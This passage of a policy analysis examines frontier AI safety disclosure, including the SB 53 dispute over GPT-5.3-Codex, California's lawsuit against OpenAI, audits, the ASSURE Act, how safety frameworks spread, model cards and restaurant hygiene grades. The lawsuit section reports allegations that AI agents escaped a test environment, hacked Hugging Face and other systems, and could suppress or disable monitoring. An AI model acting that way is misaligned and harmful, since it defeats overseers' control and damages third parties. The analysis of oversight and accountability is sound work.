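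A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. OpenAI's monitor was working when a model in training reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, but it did not stop the model.

Accuracy, compliance and effectiveness each require different evidence. To check accuracy, a reviewer compares the published text with the company's logs and test results. To check compliance, a reviewer needs internal records and a rule clear enough to tell whether the company broke it. To judge effectiveness, a reviewer has to test the model and its safeguards and know about past incidents, including any the company never made public.

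### A clause with two readings

The first public dispute under California's SB 53 was about compliance. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law began requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

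*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project took this to mean that the High rating alone required the safeguards, and found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

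| Model's abilities | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability with long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High cyber capability without long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

The readings differ only in the second row, which is where OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's system card. Readers learned about the extra condition from the same document in which OpenAI exempted the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

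Agreement on the rule's wording would still have left a dispute over whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was less cautious than it has been with some other models, and concluded from imperfect tests that the model lacked the ability. An outsider who wanted to check the decision had to ask OpenAI both what the rule meant and whether the model met its condition.

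Ambiguity also helps a company legally. A plausible reading of a vague clause may qualify for SB 53's good-faith exemption. A company that calls a new condition a clarification can argue that it has not materially changed its framework and so need not publish a justification. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

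Developers could avoid much of this by publishing worked examples with their rules. If OpenAI had included a table like the one above in its framework in 2025, the Midas Project could still have objected that the rule was too weak, but the two sides would have agreed on what the rule was.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California did sue OpenAI nine months later, over a different matter. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and filed the suit on 16 November.

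The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges several assurances that OpenAI gave its customers and the public. The right-hand column below contains allegations, which no court has ruled on.

| Assurance the state calls misleading | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems |
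| It had robust monitoring | OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later |
| Its research environments were secure enough to contain the models | The environment was flawed and exploitable |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI left protections out of models in training, or removed them, and continued despite evidence that its defences were insufficient |

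Part of this is close to what OpenAI admitted in August about gaps in its monitoring of training runs. The state still has to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, which may depend on whether people would have taken a general promise of monitoring to cover research runs.

California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, one of those policies was the Preparedness Framework, which calls for continuous and robust monitoring. If the summary is right, this is the kind of claim that SB 53 was written for.

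Yet the complaint's title page cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, here the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly creates for everyone with an internet-connected computer. California could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers conduct that another statute makes unlawful.

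The older laws have some advantages for the state. Attorney General Bonta does not have to prove that the breach fits SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, or win an argument about the wording of a framework. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, whereas SB 53 relies on fines.

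The fines under the Unfair Competition Law are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every person who received one, as a separate violation.

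#### What investigators say they could not get

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents.

Without those details, the number is hard to interpret. "Losing control" might include an agent that opened a forbidden web page as well as one that broke into a company. Bonta's announcement, quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which a reader could easily take to mean 80 similarly serious attacks. The complaint describes some other serious cases, including intrusions into foreign government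 databases of health information and an attack on OpenAI's own systems, but these don't show that all 80 were as serious.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic had reported unintended actions by its own models in October. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that since July it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. A judge may therefore see less need for the court order California wants, since OpenAI has already changed some of its practices. These steps are a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which concerns what OpenAI told people before the attack.

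The state also uses some of OpenAI's later disclosures against it. Boone notes that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its November research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Courts could reduce that incentive by giving smaller penalties to developers that disclose promptly.

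If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath. That would be a stronger check on OpenAI's statements than anything a reader of its system cards can do, but it could take years, and by then the models in question will be long out of date.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Researchers have also checked many companies at once using only public evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had accepted the White House's 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed about its conduct.

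The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so even the companies that disclosed something left out a good deal.

The study measures whether outsiders have any evidence that a company kept its word, and for weight security they mostly had none. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and a company that published a false account might score well.

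OpenAI ranked first for its public record in 2024, but two years later California accused it of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state has yet to prove its case, and the study's scores may have been right for the period they covered, but a high score for disclosure could not have shown whether OpenAI's test environments were secure. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. Some of the 2023 promises were also too vague to score with confidence, the same problem that arose over GPT-5.3-Codex.

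### Checks from inside

Better evidence usually requires access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. These seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When developers allow deeper access, they usually negotiate a private contract, and they can influence the review's timing, its scope and what the reviewer publishes.

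| Check | What the reviewer sees | Who pays | What can become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The private report and other unpublished data that Anthropic supplies | METR's donors | The review, without confidential details |
| Government testing | The model, often before release | Taxpayers | Whatever the testing body and the developer agree to publish |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their work gives them access to | Nobody, though the employee may lose a job | California protects reports to officials and within the company, not leaks to the press |
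| Audits as Brundage and colleagues propose them | Model internals, training processes, use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, depending on the level | Probably the developer, unless another arrangement replaces this | A summary or redacted report; the full one goes to the board and sometimes to regulators |

#### METR

In 2025, before its 2026 review of the Risk Report, METR assessed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk reporting, which covered the danger that a model might sabotage the company's work. METR endorsed Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to models and computing credits from them.

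Access to unpublished data lets METR check whether Anthropic's public conclusions match the evidence behind them. METR can also make its own estimates, as it did for how much faster AI research was going inside Anthropic. Readers can then compare METR's figure with the company's.

METR's right to disclose that Anthropic removed something important is a good safeguard against misleading redactions. It does not help if Anthropic never hands over a document, since METR would have to suspect that the document existed. Anthropic does not pay METR, but METR still faces pressure because it needs continued access to do its work and Anthropic can decline to invite it back.

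#### Government testers and employees

Government institutes are good at checking claims about what a model can do because they can run their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. But testing reveals little about whether staff followed the company's rules. To check that, someone has to look at emails, logs and minutes. In the United States, government testing is also voluntary for developers, so a company that expects an embarrassing result can withdraw.

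Employees may know things that testers miss, such as that a monitoring system was off during a particular run or that a manager rewrote a conclusion. One such employee can expose a false statement that hundreds of pages of documentation would not reveal. But whistleblowers come forward unpredictably, may know only part of the story, and may have a grievance. Engineers outside the safety teams may also have less protection under SB 53.

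General warnings from staff can show a court what some people who know the technology think. The California Attorney General, for example, quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But to prove that a particular assurance was false, the state needs a witness who can describe specific events.

### What an audit could promise

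Brundage and colleagues want regular audits by private experts, much as accountants examine a company's books. An audit would check a developer's claims and judge its conduct against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. It would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

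At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. Even a careful company that passes the best audit available today may therefore be unable to prove that it hid nothing.

The proposal to audit whole organisations looks sensible after the Hugging Face attack. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published six months before the attack, argues that testing models in isolation is insufficient because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. A test of the model's hacking skills would have shown that it was dangerous. An auditor who also examined the research environment might have noticed that monitoring did not cover every run, although a level 1 audit limited to one released product would probably have missed this.

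Audits can also go out of date within days, as companies change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding that monitoring covers all training runs would expire if the company started a kind of run that the auditor had not examined. Automated checks would cover the parts that change quickly, while auditors would periodically review those that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

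Payment is the hardest part to get right. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that finds too many faults may lose the next contract to a more lenient one. The paper recommends standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors and for a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of American listed companies.

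Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea. But they acknowledge that demand could grow faster than the supply of qualified people, and that audits could turn into box-ticking. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are at particular risk of this, because they don't judge whether a developer's framework is strict enough.

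### The ASSURE Act

California may go further and put evaluators inside the companies. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. She writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met SB 53's threshold for reporting. Companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about these incidents.

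| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Which developers have the heaviest duties | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
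| Incidents covered | Four narrow kinds | Also loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Internal use | Large developers summarize any risk assessments for the state | Developers must assess catastrophic risk before internal use |
| Independent oversight | Developers describe how they use third parties | The state assigns evaluators to large developers |
| Emergencies | No special powers | The Office of Emergency Services can order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

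The lower computing threshold comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. He adds that AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk.

Evaluators chosen by the state would avoid one weakness of METR's position, because a developer could not replace them for being critical. With access to the right records, they could also have checked in July whether OpenAI's monitoring was on, without waiting for Hugging Face to complain. If officials had the power to order disclosure, they might avoid a long argument over subpoenas during an emergency.

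Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, though he expects its authors to fix some technical problems. Its co-sponsors include the state's Department of Justice and Encode, whose general counsel had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Several OpenAI employees, speaking for themselves, have welcomed the bill.

Mowshowitz expects opponents to call the bill regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. He replies that the rules would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because only frontier developers would have to follow them. That is a good answer for small startups, but it is less convincing for a company just large enough to qualify, which would face the same duties as Google with far fewer lawyers and safety staff. Because the threshold is based on research spending, the rules would also cover companies that have little revenue to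 pay for compliance.

The Frontier Model Forum's objections to very short deadlines and mandatory reporting of minor events also apply to this bill. A developer can raise an alarm within an hour but can rarely find the cause that quickly. The bill would work better if the first report could be a few lines, with a full account due later.

An embedded evaluator who can read a developer's most sensitive records is a target for spies and could leak the records by accident. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share the staff's view of which risks are acceptable, and some will hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators and restricting their later employment would help keep them independent, but rotation would also remove people just as they have learned how the company works.

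Congress could also override the law, as the Trump administration wants it to do with state AI rules generally. If AB 1 survives, the public will benefit most when evaluators can publish their conclusions. An evaluator who reports only to the state might stop a company from deceiving officials, but a misleading system card could stay online.

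## Does disclosure spread good practice among developers?

When a developer publishes a safety method, its rivals can copy it instead of inventing their own. Stelling and colleagues point out that one company's commitment is also evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical. Customers, employees and regulators can then ask other companies why they haven't done the same. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". It hoped that its first Responsible Scaling Policy would encourage other developers to adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or shape new laws.

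### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed in 2023 that developers decide in advance which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Anthropic later said that both had adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", although Google DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's. Days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025.

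There is some direct evidence that developers copy from one another. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among the documents that informed it. GovAI says many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The first version, from August 2024, compared only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three companies therefore have all nine elements, so counting how many of the other nine companies have each element is a better test of whether practices have spread.

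| Element | Later companies with it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 9 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 9 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 4 |

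The policies of Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains four. Every company promised to update its policy, a promise that restricts them very little. Far fewer said when they would stop development, or that they would test a model thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating what it can do.

### Do the same words mean the same thing?

METR's comparison covers only whether a framework contains an element, so it doesn't show whether two companies would act alike. The Frontier Model Forum sees growing consensus on the structure of frameworks but significant variation in how companies apply them.

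For example, both OpenAI and Meta have a "capability threshold" for help with biological weapons. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether an attack "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose each company builds a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a rival's model that can do the same is already on the market. OpenAI's model crosses its High threshold, because nothing in 2021 could do this. Meta could argue that its model doesn't reach its critical threshold, because the novice could have used the rival's. In this case, only OpenAI's threshold clearly requires action.

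Frameworks can also diverge after companies have read one another's. In April 2025, OpenAI made it optional to test whether its models could spread disinformation (Fortune, 2025), but Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had thresholds for harmful manipulation.

In the SaferAI evaluation, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score three times the median, which suggests that companies have left many of each other's good practices uncopied. Anthropic has had an executive in charge of its safety policy since 2023, but by December 2025 only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a similar role in their frameworks. Other companies may have such an executive without saying so, but the idea had hardly spread in two years, although it was well publicized and easy to adopt.

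### A second case: reports on capabilities and safeguards

Anthropic introduced two kinds of internal document on 15 October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Capability Reports gather the evidence on what a model can do, and Safeguards Reports gather the evidence on its protections. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it too would produce Safeguards Reports. It also renamed its existing assessments of whether models had crossed its thresholds, from the Preparedness Scorecard to Capabilities Reports.

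The matching names make it very likely that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic or that both borrowed from the same source. But the first half of the change mostly renamed something OpenAI already did. The second half was more substantial, because OpenAI now had to explain how it would design strong safeguards and check that they worked.

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports, which also explain why the company decided to go ahead with development and release. GovAI wrote soon afterwards that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way.

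### Copying, or a common cause?

Companies can end up with similar policies without learning from one another's publications. The Seoul commitments are the best explanation for the timing of the later frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks 17 months after Anthropic published its policy, in the month of the deadline they had agreed to in Seoul. But the commitments can't explain the first three frameworks, which came earlier, and they didn't lead every signatory to publish one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had still not published a framework by December 2025.

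Legal duties came too late to explain most of the twelve, since the European code of practice dates from July 2025 and California's law took effect in 2026. Legal duties do explain some newer documents, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

Practices that companies first copied voluntarily can also spread through regulation. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. If so, legislators helped the early frameworks spread by drawing on them and making similar ones compulsory, even for companies that would have ignored Anthropic's example.

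Common advisers may influence developers as much as rivals do. METR developed the idea before Anthropic adopted it, and Google DeepMind lists METR alongside Anthropic and OpenAI among its sources. METR's *Published company policies*, an online index of frameworks, also includes example drafts and an offer to help companies that are considering a policy. Two companies that took METR's advice could produce similar documents without reading each other's.

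Ideas can also spread when staff move between organizations. One person who worked with METR on the original proposal later joined Anthropic and led its 2026 rewrite, though one case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

These causes are hard to separate in one recent example. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic had been piloting outside reviews since early that year, so OpenAI may have been following its example. But California sued OpenAI on the same day, after announcing an investigation in September, so legal pressure is also a plausible cause. The programme's rules also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which researchers had recommended for AI audits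 earlier in the year.

Better evidence could come from several places:

- **Unusual details.** Many companies might independently decide to test for biological risks, but fewer would independently choose the name "Safeguards Report".
- **Companies outside the agreements.** Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, count the Shanghai AI Lab among the organisations with a framework, although it did not sign the Seoul commitments. Something else must have led it to publish one.
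- **Practices that nobody requires.** If a rival adopts one soon after another company describes it, neither law nor a promise to governments can be the reason.
- **Drafts and internal messages.** These would show whose documents the authors had in front of them, and whether an adviser suggested the change.

The evidence so far suggests that the early frameworks gave later companies a model to follow, while the Seoul deadline got many of them to publish. Disclosure probably influenced the content of their frameworks more than their decision to publish one.

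### Weaker rules can spread too

Williams and colleagues at GovAI found that at least six companies explicitly or implicitly compare their own risks with those of competitors' models. Such a comparison can let a company relax its safeguards when a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

| Company | Date | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | May loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
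| Anthropic | October 2024 | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Following its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if an attack would not happen without it |
| Microsoft and Amazon | February 2025 | Compare a model's help with that of other available tools, which may include rivals' models |
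| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model without comparable ones |

The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such escape clause. Anthropic introduced its broad version in October 2024, in the same revision as its Safeguards Reports, and OpenAI adopted both ideas in April 2025. The escape clause may have spread from one company to the other in the same way as the good practice. METR had suggested a clause of this kind in 2023, so the two companies may again have drawn on a common source.

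Companies have a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a company's strict safeguards on its own model may protect very few people. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) adds that a fixed standard is clear and consistent but could hold back a developer whose competitors don't follow it.

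OpenAI's clause is the most careful of the six. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company would have to confirm rigorously that the rival's model was dangerous, announce the change publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the rival's, but that condition would still allow a large reduction. If OpenAI's filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could go down to 61% and still meet it. A third company without such a condition could then cite both companies to justify weakening its own safeguards.

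Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the necessary comparison. A developer often struggles to tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and knows less about a rival's. It may have to rely on the rival's published documents, which can exaggerate the model's abilities or leave out confidential safeguards. A careful company that discloses too little could therefore look careless and give others an excuse to weaken their protections.

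The argument for relaxing safeguards also fails for some risks. More people will get bad medical advice if two popular models give it instead of one. And if each of two models had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escaping would be almost 2%. Williams and colleagues also warn that many small reductions in safety, each defensible on its own, could add up to a large one, though they cite no case of a company using its clause.

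Until February 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and promises stronger safeguards only if its rivals adopt them too or it has a clear lead. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's new reports.

The next major revision, Google DeepMind's 17 April update to its framework, did not fit that prediction. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, reports that the company raised its security standard for models that people could misuse and started to track some risks earlier. But when Google DeepMind decides how much risk to accept, it still considers whether similarly capable public models have few protections. One revision can't show that weaker commitments won't spread,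 and OpenAI's planned rewrite will be another test.

Anthropic's policy also has two clauses that work in the opposite direction. Under the first, if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard and Anthropic could do the same for similar effort or cost, it promises to make "a significant effort" to match or exceed it, though not to delay a model in the meantime. Under the second, Anthropic promises to delay if necessary when it has a model that could automate AI research and there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has contained the catastrophic risk. GovAI encourages other companies to adopt commitments like the first.

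### What can a rival use?

Descriptions of processes are the easiest information for developers to share and copy, because they reveal little about a model and a company can adapt them without knowing how its rival's software works. This helps explain why all twelve frameworks include procedures for updates and accountability. But a company can copy a framework's headings without knowing how to test a model.

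Test methods are probably more useful when described in enough detail for others to repeat. To repeat a test, a rival needs the tasks, the tools the model could use, the time and money spent drawing out its best performance, and the scoring rules. Only four of the nine later companies say they will try to draw out a model's full capabilities, and a detailed example might help the others more than another statement of principle. Developers could use the Frontier Model Forum to share details that are too dangerous to publish.

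Developers can also learn from each other's failures. Anthropic once required its testers to use computing power equal to 1% of a model's training to draw out its abilities, and to keep a sixfold safety margin below the next threshold. It dropped both figures in 2024 because it found that specific methods could become outdated and that the science of testing could not yet support a precise margin. It later disclosed that its models pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so these tests can no longer show that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that it is high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A competitor that reads this can avoid relying on quick tests alone and start its own trials earlier.

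Safeguards are often easier for other companies to reuse than the results of a test on one model, because another company's model may behave differently. Anthropic says that some companies have introduced filters for biological weapons similar to its own, though it doesn't name them or show that they learned from its publications. To decide whether to copy a filter, a company needs to know how many attacks it stops, how many legitimate requests it blocks and what it costs to run. Anthropic would need much the same information about a rival's safeguard to carry out its promise to match it.

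## Does disclosure help users choose?

Customers, unlike rival developers, use disclosure to decide which model to use or to learn what to watch for in the one they already have. How much a document helps them depends on what else they can find out and how easily they can switch.

Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use has several good options, often free, and can switch in minutes. They can judge each one's tone and speed in an afternoon, but that isn't long enough to notice that a model gets one medical question in 50 wrong, or to learn what the company does with private conversations. The system card may help with the error rate, but developers write cards mainly for specialists.

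A business that buys access can read the card and the developer's documentation, question the sales staff, and test models on its own work. It has few alternatives, because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models. Switching also costs money, since staff have to rewrite their instructions and repeat their tests.

Programmers who download a model and run it themselves have by far the most choice. Hugging Face hosted about 75,000 models in October 2022 and nearly twice as many five months later. Programmers can examine a downloaded model, alter it, and keep using the same version for as long as they like. Mamirov and colleagues found that model cards usually cover practical matters such as the computing power a model requires. But many downloadable models have had no card.

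### What happened when models got fuller cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined every model on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 had a model card, but those accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers of popular models have more reason to write cards, so this doesn't show that cards attract users.

The researchers used software to look for standard sections in each card. About 74% of cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. A programmer could therefore often learn how the developer had trained a model, but seldom where it fails. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were more complete, but only 39% had a section on limitations.

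The team then tested whether better cards change what people do. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-authored the paper wrote new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took around 40 minutes each. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

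The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. The average increase across all 42 models was about 12%, nearly all of it from the second batch.

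Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is doubtful, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and a holiday should slow downloads of the comparison models too. The researchers also point out that the sample was small, so the gap between the batches may be partly due to chance.

A bigger problem is that downloads are a poor measure of whether users chose well. A card can attract users by explaining how to get started, even if the model is bad. If disclosure helps people choose, a card that describes a serious flaw should reduce downloads of that model and lead people to choose a better one. A stronger trial would vary how openly developers described flaws in the cards and check whether programmers ended up with models that suited their work.

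None of this research tested system cards on ordinary users. The Hugging Face trial involved people who download models, and the surveys of cards from 2025 covered what the documents contain, not how readers use them.

Simpler labels are starting to appear. In October 2026, a group including the MIT Media Lab launched ImpactBench, which tests whether leading models support or undermine people's well-being. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that ImpactBench summarizes its results as an "AI Nutrition Label". Researchers could test such a label by showing it to half of a group of new users, giving the other half the same facts in a long document, and recording which chatbot each person was using a month later. A similar experiment could give purchasing staff two models, one that the researchers know is better for the job, and test whether the system cards help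 them identify it.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Economists have studied in detail a much simpler disclosure, the hygiene grades displayed by restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display their inspection results. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card showing an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was below 70. They took off five points for food at the wrong temperature, for example, and three for signs of cockroaches. Each city in the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, and most soon did.

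*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) analysed inspections and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Compulsory hygiene grade cards raised hygiene scores by an average of 4.4 points, or about 5%. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

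Scores could have risen without kitchens getting any cleaner, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a low grade could drive customers away. The fall in illness suggested that kitchens really had improved.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader disputed that part of the study in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994 and were already falling. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect". They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

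Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness did fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They agreed that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but the outbreak is the better explanation because it also accounts for the fall before 1998. The evidence that customers used the grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that food became safer. Part of the rise in scores may again be due to lenient inspectors.

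The restaurant grades were easy to use for reasons that don't apply to system cards. An outside inspector gave every restaurant in the county a single letter on the same scale, and customers saw it at the door, when they could still go elsewhere. A developer chooses most of the tests in its own system card and publishes the card on a website that someone opening a chatbot may never visit.

Where people see the information seems to matter a great deal. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A warning shown only on the pages of restaurants with poor hygiene reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with a warning were also less likely to get a second one. An AI company or an app store could similarly show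 a short warning about the risk of hidden instructions when a user is about to give a model access to their email, instead of only listing that risk in a table in the system card.

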